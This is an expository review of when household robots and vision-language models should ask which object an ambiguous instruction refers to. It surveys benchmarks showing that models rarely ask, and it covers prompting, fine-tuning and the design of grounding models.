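# When a robot should ask which object was meant before acting

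## What does it mean for an instruction to leave the object open?

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts in a physical or simulated space. The usual example is a household robot, which people direct with ordinary sentences such as "bring me the mug" or "put the book away." Each sentence contains a referring expression, the words that pick out an object. The robot has to link those words to something in the room, which researchers call grounding. Grounding is harder when the words fit several objects. The robot can then act on one of them, look around for more evidence, or ask the user a clarification question. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, trace the robotics work on such questions to a 2018 system that could ask a person for help when several image regions matched a description. Since then, research has moved from whether a robot can ask to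 what it should ask and when.

A kitchen has four mugs: a white one on the counter, a white one on the shelf, a red one on the counter and a blue one on the shelf. The user says "bring me the mug". The user means one of them, the target, but the robot does not know which. Suppose all the robot's evidence (the user's habits, where the user is standing, what the user did a minute ago) supports probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, in that order. A robot that always fetches the most likely mug will bring the wrong one six times in ten.

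### Where the choice happens

Many designs divide the work between a component that finds objects, a planner that turns the instruction into steps, and an action policy that moves the arm. Which of these selects one mug out of four depends on the design.

The ambiguity can be lost before any planning starts, because a grounding model usually has to return a single region. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) sets such models a task in which they take an image and an instruction and return one box around one object. Given an image of the kitchen and "the mug", such a model returns a box around one of the four mugs, and the planner receives no information about the other three.

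If perception passes all four objects to the planner, the planner chooses. The planner is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) studies VLMs in this role. A plan needs an object in every pick-up step, so the VLM writes one in. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) gives an example from a planner built on a text-only language model. The plan has the robot handle the potato when the instruction mentions it, but a plate when the instruction uses "the heated one" instead. Anyone who reads the plan before the arm moves can at least see the mistake.

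A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction into robot actions, and it may not produce a readable plan. In the common design, as *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a pretrained vision-language model encodes the camera image and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, converts that encoding into continuous motion. The policy is a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid v, \ell)$ over actions $a$, given the visual input $v$ and the instruction $\ell$. No variable in it represents the chosen object, so the choice exists only as a higher probability of arm movements toward that object. For example, Xu and colleagues gave a VLA that they had trained in a single stage four cans and the instruction "Move any can to the bowl", which was not in the training data. The instruction doesn't favor any can, but the VLA went for the red can 61% of the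 time and the black can 36%, which leaves 3% for the other two.

Researchers therefore watch the arm to find out which object a VLA has selected. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), for instance, records where the gripper first closes. A VLA may also have no way to refrain from acting. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), two versions of the VLA GR00T N1.7 started moving in every episode, even when the instruction was empty. However, *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, describes variants that parse the scene and verify the intended target when a command is ambiguous.

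Any of these designs can result in a silent pick, where the robot acts on one of several candidates without asking which was meant or mentioning that it had a choice.

### More than one thing fits

Cecchinato and colleagues define the situation formally. In a slightly simplified notation, fix one image and one instruction, and let $B$ be the set of boxes around objects in the image. A function $\phi(b)$ equals 1 if the object in box $b$ satisfies the instruction's description and 0 if it does not. The candidates are the boxes that pass:

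$$C = \{ b \in B : \phi(b) = 1 \}$$

An instruction is ambiguous when it leaves more than one candidate object and unambiguous when it leaves exactly one. "The mug" leaves four candidates in the kitchen. "The white mug" leaves two, and if the robot learns only the color from the word "white", their probabilities rescale from 0.40 and 0.30 to about 0.57 and 0.43. "The red mug" leaves one.

By this definition, ambiguity depends on both the sentence and the scene. The phrase "the apple" needs context when there are several apples in front of the robot, but *REI-Bench* classes such phrases as explicit expressions with only one possible object, and puts pronouns in a separate class that needs context.

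A robot also normally has more information than one image and one sentence. In an example from Cecchinato and colleagues, two mugs stand side by side and a person says "take that mug". The robot can tell which mug is meant from the preceding conversation, though not from the image. *What Matters, When?* (2026) includes context in its formula, in which the correct action requires one particular object, given a set of candidates, an instruction and the current context. In its medical example, the state of an instrument determines which receptacle the robot should put it in. For deciding whether to ask, it is therefore more useful to define referent ambiguity narrowly, as the state in which more than one candidate fits and nothing available to the agent settles which is the target.

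An instruction most plainly leaves the object open when it gives only a class name, as in "pass me the mug" with several mugs in view. Adding a property helps only if it separates the objects, so "pass me the white object" is still ambiguous if two things are white. Some adjectives also have no clear cutoff. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "the large chair" and "the nice book". "The largest chair" would pick out one chair, but the number of large chairs depends on what the listener counts as large.

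The meaning of spatial words can depend on the speaker's position. If the user faces the robot across the counter, "the mug to the left of the kettle" is one mug from the user's side and a different one from the robot's. Each reading gives exactly one mug, so the formal definition needs a slight extension, in which $\phi$ counts an object as fitting if it fits on either reading.

Pronouns, as in "put it on the table", depend entirely on what came before to identify the object. So do sentences that omit the object. In Japanese, a speaker can say just "取って", roughly "pass", and leave the listener to work out what to pass. Cecchinato and colleagues note that such omissions are also common in Chinese and Korean.

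Published taxonomies differ somewhat in how they classify these instructions. Yeke and colleagues put "Move that over there" under "underspecified intent" and keep "ambiguous referent" for cases like "the wooden block" among several blocks. They also judge every instruction without conversation history or pointing gestures. A score for "ambiguous" instructions on one benchmark may therefore cover sentences that are classified differently on another.

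Several similar problems call for a different response. If the user asks for the green mug and there isn't one, the robot shouldn't ask "which one?" Yeke and colleagues call this a missing referent, and their example is a request for a rubber duck in a scene without one. Ding and colleagues give the example "deal with the cup", where the verb is unclear even though the object is known. The speaker might want the cup set upright, moved or put in the bin.

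Unstated preferences are harder to distinguish from referent ambiguity. "Hand me my favorite drink", another example from Yeke and colleagues, describes one drink, but the robot can't identify it by sight alone. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses "I'm thirsty" as a typical vague request. That request names no object, and the speaker may not have a particular one in mind. All of these cases could involve the same four mugs, with only the instruction changing.

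### Why the robot might not know

A robot can be unsure between two mugs for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes the information that would identify the object is in the room but missing from the camera image. For example, a user asks for "the mug with my name on it", but both white mugs have their printed sides facing the wall. Liu and Yang call this observation incompleteness. The term also covers print too small for the camera to resolve from its position and objects outside its view. In one of their trials, the user wanted a particular box of tablets, but the first image showed only other boxes. Reasoning about that image could not have produced the right answer, but moving the camera did.

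Sometimes the image contains enough information to identify the object, but the model still picks the wrong one. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, told to fetch a yellow lemon, picked up a yellow lotion bottle. In 15 of the 18 failures to reach the right object in that analysis, the arm lifted something that shared a salient cue with the target, such as color or shape. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), policies often tried to grasp a red block that had replaced a red apple, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues saw $\pi_{0.5}$ confuse a grape with an eggplant. These instructions were clear enough that a person in the same room would not have needed to ask anything, and a question from the robot would have made the user compensate for the model's poor visual recognition.

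Sometimes the robot has correctly recognized every object and still cannot tell which one the user meant, because it lacks a fact that only the user knows. In another of Liu and Yang's trials, three medicine boxes lay on a table and the robot had read their names, but it needed the user to say that the medicine was for a stomach complaint. Liu and Yang distinguish questions about what is physically there, which the robot can answer by observing, from questions about what is wanted, which the user can answer.

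An ambiguous instruction and a model's failure to tell objects apart can look alike in the model's internal state. *CLUE* (2026) describes an instruction as ambiguous when its words align with several image regions at once, and detects this from the model's attention maps. Attention would be expected to spread over two mugs if the user had left the choice open, but it might also do so if the model could not tell a red mug from an orange one. Ding and colleagues raise a related problem with systems that judge ambiguity by the model's own confidence, since a model may be confident about an ambiguous instruction and uncertain about a clear one.

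A robot can also pick the wrong object when the instruction is clear. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robot policies for an object other than the one associated with the scene. Both objects were in view, but the policies mostly picked up the associated one.

### Why people say "the mug" anyway

"The white mug on the counter" is only four words longer than "the mug" and leaves no doubt about which mug is meant. Still, the user isn't to blame for saying "the mug," because competent speakers use short descriptions, and there are good explanations for why they do.

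The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he expressed this expectation as a set of maxims. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) asks speakers to be as informative as the exchange requires and, more tentatively, no more informative than that. He also asks them to avoid ambiguity and to be brief. These demands can conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes of the maxims generally. Grice also observed that hearers may look for a point in extra detail, so a user who specifies the white mug on the counter when only one mug is in sight may make the listener wonder about other mugs.

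Grice's maxims mostly concern what the speaker should do. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that the listener helps establish what the speaker is referring to. They seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners, gave each student the same 12 abstract figures, and had one student tell the other how to arrange them in a given order. Each pair did this six times. Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round, over several turns, and 8 in the sixth. One speaker began with a long description of a skater with both arms stuck out and ended with "the ice skater". The pairs reached these shorter phrases together. The speaker offered a phrase, and the listener accepted it, added to it, replaced it or asked "Which one?", until both were satisfied. *Collaborating on Referring Expressions* later turned this process into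 an algorithm with the moves present, judge and refashion.

On this account, people minimize their joint effort, and a speaker may knowingly start with a phrase that is not good enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons: the speaker has no time to plan a better one, a full description would be too complex to take in at once, or the speaker does not know what the listener will accept. The last reason applies well to the kitchen. A user calling from the sofa may have forgotten that there are four mugs, and the easiest way to find out is to say "the mug" and wait to see whether anyone objects.

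When an instruction leaves the object open, a robot that picks one without asking misleads the user. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed that when a listener carries on, both sides treat this as a sign that the listener has understood. A robot that sets off toward the counter without a word therefore signals, by the conventions of human conversation, that "the mug" was enough to identify the object.

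It is less certain how far the account applies to robots, because the students could talk as much as they liked and had to get every figure right. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested the idea of least joint effort with people and a robot, and concluded that it depends on context. Participants reported more effort when the robot's responses were explicit or incorrect than when they were implicit or correct. They noticed the robot's own effort only when its responses were both explicit and incorrect. Checking everything aloud therefore does not necessarily make a robot a good conversational partner.

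### When any mug will do

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs hold that people aim for understanding only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and for some purposes any object that fits the instruction will do. In Grice's example of giving the right amount, someone repairing a car needs four screws, and the helper should hand over four, not two or six. If the screws come from a box of identical ones, the helper has no reason to ask which four. "Move any can to the bowl" doesn't call for a question either, even when there are four cans, because the speaker has said that the choice does not matter.

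Benchmark designers don't treat every instruction that fits several objects as ambiguous. Yeke and colleagues' example of an ambiguous referent specifies "distinguishable" wooden blocks. Ding and colleagues count an instruction as ambiguous only if it forces the agent to make a hazardous guess or ask for clarification, which excludes vagueness that nobody minds. They also count an instruction as clear if it picks out a fixed set, as "bring me the mugs" does.

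Objects that look identical are not always interchangeable. Ding and colleagues' paper opens with a surgeon who asks a robot for "the vial" when the tray holds both a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anesthetic. The two vials could look much the same to a camera. The stakes are lower in the kitchen, but the white mug on the shelf might be clean and the one on the counter half full of someone else's coffee. If both are clean and the user has no preference between them, the robot can treat the two white mugs as a single option with a probability of 0.70, and the only question worth asking is whether the user wanted a white mug at all.

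## How often do models choose an object without asking?

Two benchmarks, from December 2025 and May 2026, directly measure how often models choose an object without asking. When a request fitted several objects and the prompt did not encourage asking, the models asked or otherwise held back between 0% and 11% of the time. Only one of the benchmarks also tested people, who held back 89% of the time. Two other benchmarks from 2026 set the easier task of labelling an instruction as ambiguous or clear.

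### Two red bowls and no question

Yeke and colleagues built RoboAbstention, the May 2026 benchmark, to test VLMs as robot planners. It contains 1,250 images, 250 from each of five datasets, and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. They produced the instructions in three steps. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image with their color, material, size, state and location, and added a few objects that were not there. A rule-based program then searched these lists for problems, such as several objects of the same class with the same listed properties. Finally, the program inserted its findings into templates, so an image with two red bowls might produce the instruction "pick up the red bowl".

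The benchmark covers eight kinds of problem, and 420 of its instructions could refer to more than one object. Each model received an image, an instruction and a description of the robot's abilities, and replied with what it would do. GPT-5.4 Mini then classified each reply as acting or abstaining, counting both questions and refusals as abstaining. The table shows how often each model abstained when several objects fit the instruction and when the requested object was not in the image.

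| Model | Several objects fit (420) | Requested object missing (1,250) | All instructions (6,069) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (0.0%) | 130 (10.4%) | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6 (1.4%) | 290 (23.2%) | 9.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 8 (1.9%) | 396 (31.7%) | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 (2.4%) | 742 (59.4%) | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 (3.8%) | 596 (47.7%) | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 (6.0%) | 940 (75.2%) | 39.0% |

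On average, the six models abstained 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object, the lowest rate of any category, and 41.3% of the time when the object was missing. GPT-5.4 never abstained in 420 attempts. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google offers specifically for robots, abstained eight times. The models were available in May 2026, and most of their developers have since released newer ones.

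Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe the replies in which GPT-5.4 should have abstained and group them by type of failure. The largest group contains 964 arbitrary choices. In one, GPT-5.4 planned to move the wooden block on the right, although the instruction did not specify a block. Only 420 instructions had an ambiguous referent, so GPT-5.4 must also have made arbitrary choices on many other instructions, such as "move that over there". In another 702 replies, it treated an uncertain object as if the image confirmed it, and in 430 it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box. In 287, it planned to search for an object that was not in view and then pick it up, which is arguably reasonable for a robot that can move its camera.

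Some features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they might be in a real kitchen. The default prompt included an instruction to be "concise and action-oriented" and did not mention that the models could ask. The judge also counted a reply as acting if it noted a problem but went ahead. A robot that announces "there are two red bowls, so I will take the nearer one" has not made a silent pick, because the user has a chance to object. The share of silent picks could therefore be lower than the 97.4% of replies in which the models acted.

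The judge's mistakes could push the numbers in the other direction. Four people labeled 200 replies, and the judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with their final labels on 97.5%. Its published precision and recall imply that it missed two of the 53 abstentions and mistook three of the 147 actions for abstentions. At that rate, it would mistake about nine of 420 actions for abstentions, which is roughly the number of abstentions it counted for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. It counted none for GPT-5.4, which suggests that it makes this mistake less often on ambiguous referents, but abstention rates this low are close to the limit of what the judge can measure.

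The more serious problem is that some of the objects may have been interchangeable, like two identical red bowls, so no question was needed. Yeke and colleagues made requests such as "hand me my favorite drink" only from groups of similar objects that differed in some visible property. They got such requests from 242 images, compared with 420 for ambiguous referents. The two categories use different templates, which may explain part of the difference, but in many of the other 178 images the objects may have looked alike. Some images may also show only one bowl, if Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same bowl twice.

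These problems explain only a small part of the result. Even if all 65 abstentions by the six models were on the 242 images with visible differences, the average abstention rate on those images would be just 4.5%.

### People hold back where models answer

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found much the same with questions instead of commands in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. In their benchmark, AbstainEQA, an agent sees images recorded while moving through a home and is asked a question about the home. The benchmark pairs 1,636 questions that the agent should not answer with 1,636 that it can. Some of the unanswerable questions don't specify which object is meant, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets.

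Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on none of the questions that didn't specify which object was meant, GPT-5 on 3.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.4% and GPT-4o on 5.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had the best result of the models, at 10.6%. People abstained on 88.6%. As on RoboAbstention, the models did far better with other kinds of problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86.3% of the questions for which the images lacked the necessary information, such as who had put a vase on the table.

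Such questions are also common. Before building the benchmark, Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to write questions about videos of indoor scenes. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% called for abstention, although that figure covers every kind of problem in the benchmark, not just unclear objects.

In a second version of the test, the agent has to move through the home to find the answer. When questions called for abstention, the rate at which it reached its target fell from 77.2% to 61.4%, and the average number of images it processed rose from 36 to 51. According to the supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, questions with an unclear object made up 45% of the cases in which the agent's path got shorter and 23% of those in which it got longer. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent stopped too early. It would also be consistent with the agent settling for the first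 object that matched.

AbstainEQA used GPT-4o to classify answers, with instructions to count any candidate answer as a failure to abstain, even if it offered several possibilities. But naming several possibilities is often the best response to a spoken question. *AQuA* (2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about images, recommends this over asking when only two or three interpretations are plausible. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) also accepts it, and counts a response as an "over-answer" only if it commits to one answer when several objects fit.

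At least one newer model does list the possibilities in simple scenes. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses CLEVR, computer-generated images of geometric shapes, and deletes words from clear questions until two or more objects fit. For example, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" becomes "What shape is the metal object?" On questions about an object's properties, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned several objects in 79% of its answers to the ambiguous versions and 3% of its answers to the clear ones. A robot that has to deliver one mug can't respond with a list, but a model that detects the other mugs has the information it needs to ask which one was meant.

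### A vague word is easier to notice than a second mug

The models tested on RoboAbstention reacted more to the wording of a request than to the number of objects in view. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 60.3% of the requests that depended on the user's taste, such as the one for a favorite drink, but on 1.9% of those with an ambiguous referent. Both kinds of request involve several objects of the same class, so the difference apparently came from words like "favorite".

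Cecchinato and colleagues tested this contrast with JAG-D, a Japanese benchmark from 2026 with 480 instructions, each paired with an image from a robot's point of view. Of these instructions, 232 are ambiguous. In the "same object" and "same attribute" cases, the ambiguity comes from the scene, where several objects share the named class or property. It comes from the sentence when the instruction uses a pronoun or omits the object. The models only had to answer "ambiguous" or "non-ambiguous", and did not have to act or ask.

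The table gives the percentage that each model labeled correctly, for some of the prompts that Cecchinato and colleagues tried.

| Model and prompt | Clear | Same object | Same attribute | Pronoun | Omitted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, English, with examples | 94.4 | 32.8 | 54.5 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, English, no examples | 96.8 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 72.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, Japanese, no examples | 83.1 | 56.9 | 41.8 | 86.9 | 93.1 |
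| Gemma 3, Japanese, with examples | 65.3 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| EvoVLM-JP, Japanese, with examples | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With its best prompt, Qwen3-VL recognized every case where the instruction omitted the object, but only 19 of the 58 cases (32.8%) where the scene contained several objects of the same class. A model can spot a missing noun or an unclear pronoun from the text alone, but it has to count the mugs in the image to know that "the mug" is ambiguous. Cecchinato and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues in the language and do little reasoning about the scene.

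The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Without examples, switching the prompt from English to Japanese raised Qwen3-VL's recognition of same-object cases from 6.9% to 56.9%. The prompt may also have caused some of the errors, because it called an instruction ambiguous "if the mentioned object is not clearly identifiable in the image". On one reasonable reading of that definition, "the mug" is clear if a mug is plainly visible. The models were also small, with 8 billion parameters for Qwen3-VL and 12 billion for Gemma 3, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

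EvoVLM-JP scored perfectly on ambiguous instructions only because it called every instruction ambiguous, including the clear ones. Another Japanese model, Sarashina2, called almost everything ambiguous when the prompt contained examples and almost nothing ambiguous when it didn't. Gemma 3 had a milder version of this problem. It scored 77.6% on same-object cases, much better than Qwen3-VL, but also mislabeled about a third of the clear instructions.

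Ambi3D, the benchmark of Ding and colleagues, is much larger, with 22,081 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes. Three annotators labeled each instruction, and Ding and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed, which removed the borderline cases. Of the remaining instructions, 52.5% are ambiguous. The clear ones include many that look ambiguous at first, such as "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. Ding and colleagues tested ten existing models without training them on the task: six 3D language models, which take in a representation of the whole scene, and four video models, which received eight frames. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of these ten models and for AmbiVer, the system that Ding and colleagues built.

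| Model | Clear | Several of one class | Vague adjective | Viewpoint | Vague verb | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin3D | 94.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 78.2 | 27.5 | 66.7 | 48.7 | 23.3 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA-Video | 20.5 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 57.9 |
| LLaVA-3D | 54.3 | 59.6 | 95.6 | 62.9 | 91.0 | 64.2 |
| AmbiVer | 67.7 | 53.6 | 87.6 | 78.1 | 58.6 | 66.2 |

Five of the six 3D language models scored below 52.5% overall, the score a program would get by labeling every instruction ambiguous. Most of these models, like Robin3D, labeled nearly every instruction clear. LLaVA-Video had the opposite bias and labeled four out of five clear instructions ambiguous.

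Qwen3-VL found 27.5% of the cases with several objects of one class, close to its 32.8% on JAG-D. It did much better when the instruction contained a vague adjective, as in "the large chair". Vague wording alone doesn't explain the improvement, however, since Qwen3-VL caught only 23.3% of the vague verbs, such as "adjust the lamp".

AmbiVer addresses the counting problem by looking for candidates before a model judges the instruction. It extracts the target noun from the sentence and runs an object detector on selected frames from a video of the room. The same chair usually appears in several frames, so AmbiVer has to work out which detections show the same object. It traces a ray from each camera position through the detected object. It treats two detections as one object if their rays pass within 30 centimeters of each other and the angle between the rays and the relative sizes of the detections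 are also plausible. Qwen3-VL then receives pictures of up to six objects and a view of the room from above, and decides whether the instruction is ambiguous.

This roughly doubled Qwen3-VL's success rate with several objects of one class, from 27.5% to 53.6%, but its accuracy on clear instructions fell from 78.2% to 67.7%. When Ding and colleagues removed the step that merges detections, overall accuracy dropped from 66.2% to 58.6%, since the system could then count one chair seen from three angles as three chairs. The complete system takes about 7.5 seconds per instruction and beats LLaVA-3D by only two percentage points.

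AmbiVer's lead was larger on 2,079 new instructions for a different set of scenes. It scored 71.5%, while the best existing model scored 64.1%. Since 64.3% of those instructions are clear, that model did no better than a program that always answers "clear".

### Telling the model that it may ask

Yeke and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would make planners abstain more often, using 1,000 of their instructions. They added a list of situations in which the robot should abstain, including one in which several objects could be the target. With the list, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 90.8% of the instructions, up from 18.2%. Adding examples instead of the list raised the rate to 90.5%. One example describes two similar bottles and includes "Which bottle should I move?" in a good reply. With both the list and the examples, Gemini abstained on 93.6% of the instructions, and GPT-5.4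 Mini went from 15.4% to 88.6%. These figures combine all eight categories, but they show that the models can abstain much more often than they do by default.

RoboAbstention scores do not show that the models asked at the right times. The prompt includes one example of a clear instruction that the robot should carry out, but every instruction in the test calls for abstention, so a robot that refused every request would score 100%.

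AbstainEQA does have clear questions, and Wu and colleagues tried a similar prompt there. They report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified. AbstainEQA has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the share $f$ of answerable questions on which a model wrongly abstained follows from its recall $r$ and precision $p$:

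$$f = \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

With the default prompt, Claude 4.5 abstained on 1% of the unanswerable questions. When explicitly instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 86.5% of them. Its precision was 60.9%, which implies that it also abstained on about 56% of the answerable questions. GPT-5 abstained on 69.6% of the unanswerable questions and 11% of the answerable ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 76.3% and 19%, and people on 92.0% and 6%.

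GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well once the prompt raised the possibility, although their default behavior didn't show this. Smaller models may gain nothing. With a similar short prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained more often but got no better at choosing when to abstain. Its recall rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, while the share of questions it handled correctly went from 60.0% to 59.1%.

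A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. Human annotators compared the models' stated reasons with the actual problem, and the two matched in 67% of Claude 4.5's abstentions, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 83% of GPT-5's. A robot that abstains because it fails to detect any mug will not ask which mug the user wants.

### Larger models, more reasoning and fine-tuning

Larger models are not reliably better at abstaining. GPT-5.4 and the smaller Mini and Nano versions abstained on 12.9%, 14.2% and 12.5% of all RoboAbstention instructions, and on 0, 2 and 3 of the 420 with an ambiguous referent. In the Qwen3-VL family, recall on AbstainEQA rose from 23.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.9% at 8 billion, but was 31.3% at 32 billion.

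Models often abstained less when they reasoned more before replying. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the RoboAbstention instructions with no reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. For missing objects, the rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model with more time to reason may use it to construct a workaround. For ambiguous referents, abstentions rose from 2 to 7 out of 420, a change too small to support a conclusion. On AbstainEQA, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3-VL model had a recall of 21.7%, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary version. *AbstentionBench*, which tests language models on unanswerable questions, also found that reasoning made models worse at abstaining when they should.

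Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, improved accuracy the most. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the ten existing models on 19,950 of the Ambi3D instructions and tested them on 2,131 others, from scenes not in the training data. The fine-tuned models scored between 76.9% and 82.8%. Qwen3-VL reached 82.2%, compared with 56.8% on the whole dataset before fine-tuning. AmbiVer scored 84.8% on the same test instructions but only 66.2% on the whole dataset. Ding and colleagues don't explain this large difference, so AmbiVer's narrow lead over the fine-tuned models doesn't mean much.

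It isn't clear how much the fine-tuned models learned about scenes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AbstainEQA, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 86.5%. When they repeated the experiment, accuracy was 85.9% with random images and 86.5% with no images. A classifier that used only word frequencies also reached 85.9%. The model had learned which wordings tend to go with abstention. When they asked what the painting on the wall depicted, the model asked which painting they meant, both in a room with three paintings and in a room with one.

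Ambi3D is partly protected against this because its clear and ambiguous instructions are similar in length and many of the clear ones look ambiguous. However, people wrote these misleading clear instructions, while GPT-4o generated many of the ambiguous ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart by style. Testing a fine-tuned model without the images would show how accurate it can be from style alone, but Ding and colleagues do not report such a test. They removed the images only from AmbiVer, whose accuracy then fell to 54.0%.

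### A silent pick is not always a wrong pick

RoboAbstention measures how often models act without asking. Because the study had no users, it has no record of which object was wanted, so it can't show how often the models would bring the wrong one.

The relation between the two is simple to work out for the kitchen. Let $p_i$ be the probability that mug $i$ is the target, $q_i$ the probability that the robot picks mug $i$ when it doesn't ask, and $a$ the probability that it asks. Suppose that the user always answers correctly and that the robot's choice depends on the target only through the evidence behind the $p_i$. The robot then brings the wrong mug with probability

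$$P(\text{wrong}) = (1-a)\left(1 - \sum_i q_i p_i\right)$$

When "the mug" could mean any of four mugs, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, a robot that never asks is wrong 60% of the time if it always takes the most likely mug and 75% of the time if it picks each with equal probability. If it picks each mug as often as that mug is the target, it is right with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so it is wrong 70% of the time. A robot that asks as rarely as the models on RoboAbstention ($a$ = 2.6%) and otherwise takes the most likely mug is still wrong 58% of the time.

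Picking without asking does less harm when the robot has better evidence or the user is less particular. If the user says "the white mug", the better guess is wrong 43% of the time. If the user says "the mug" but would be equally happy with either white one, fetching a white mug is wrong 30% of the time. If the user has just washed the white mug on the counter and is standing next to it with a teapot, the robot's guess might be wrong only 5% of the time. A benchmark that counts only whether the robot asked would give all of these cases the same score.

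JAG-D does record the target, so it offers a rough check on real images. In a second experiment, Cecchinato and colleagues had models draw a box around the object the instruction referred to. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the target's box was at least half of the area the two covered together. With only the image and the instruction, Qwen3-VL found the target in 55.2% of the cases with several objects of the same class. A robot that relied on it without asking would thus have brought the right object slightly more than half the time. Ambiguity doesn't account for all of the errors, since Qwen3-VL also missed the target in 12.5% of the clear cases.

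Models that don't ask can choose the right object much more often when they are given the conversation that preceded the instruction. When Cecchinato and colleagues included it, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 24% to 84.5% for instructions that omitted the object, and from 21% to 63.9% for those with a pronoun. The improvement came from the conversation's content. Accuracy on ambiguous instructions was 38% both with no conversation and with an irrelevant one of similar length, but 65% with the original turns in random order. Two older grounding models, GLIP and MDETR, can't process a whole conversation, so GPT-5.2 first condensed it into a short description of the target. This raised GLIP's overall accuracy from 27% to 53% and MDETR's from 25% to 54%.

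The conversation helped least when several objects of the same class were in view. Qwen3-VL's accuracy there rose from 55.2% to 62.1%, so it still chose the wrong box in 38% of cases. No model could have inferred every target, because the conversation leaves the target open by design for a quarter of the ambiguous instructions. In one of these, the robot and the user discuss two white mugs on a coffee table, and the user then says "Could you hand me the mug?" Although the robot has described the scene correctly, nothing the user said indicates which mug they meant, so it can only guess or ask.

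## Why do models choose instead of asking?

The likely causes differ by component. A grounding model returns one box because its training data has one box per phrase. A VLA usually has no way to ask. A VLM planner can ask, but it may have learned in training that people prefer an answer. The evidence for these causes is good for grounding models and VLAs but thin for planners, the only ones of the three that can question the user today.

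### One phrase, one box

Many grounding models are trained on datasets like RefCOCO, which pairs each phrase with one correct box in a photograph. The phrases come from a two-player game in which one player described a marked object and the other had to click on it. Ambiguous descriptions tended to fail, so the data contains few cases like "the mug" with four mugs in view. A model trained on such data scores the candidate boxes and returns the highest-scoring one.

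Training can also push the other candidates' scores down. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (Spirit AI Agent Team, 2026) describes a typical loss, which treats every predicted box without a matching annotation as a negative example. If the annotation for "the mug" marked only the white mug on the counter, this loss would teach the model that the other three mugs don't fit the phrase.

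In some newer datasets, a phrase can refer to no object, one object or several. These include gRefCOCO and Ref-ZOM for general scenes and RoboRefIt for robotic ones. A model for this task scores each candidate, discards those below a threshold, removes duplicates and returns whatever is left, which may be nothing. A robot could then report that there is no green mug, although general VLMs are still poor at recognizing that an object is absent. The Spirit AI Agent Team found that Qwen3.5, at both 4 and 9 billion parameters, did substantially worse when the requested object was absent than when there was exactly one.

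A robot still can't tell from several boxes which object the user meant. The correct output for "find all red cups" is a box around every red cup, so four boxes for "the mug" would mean that the user wants four mugs. The datasets have no label for "one of these, but it is unclear which".

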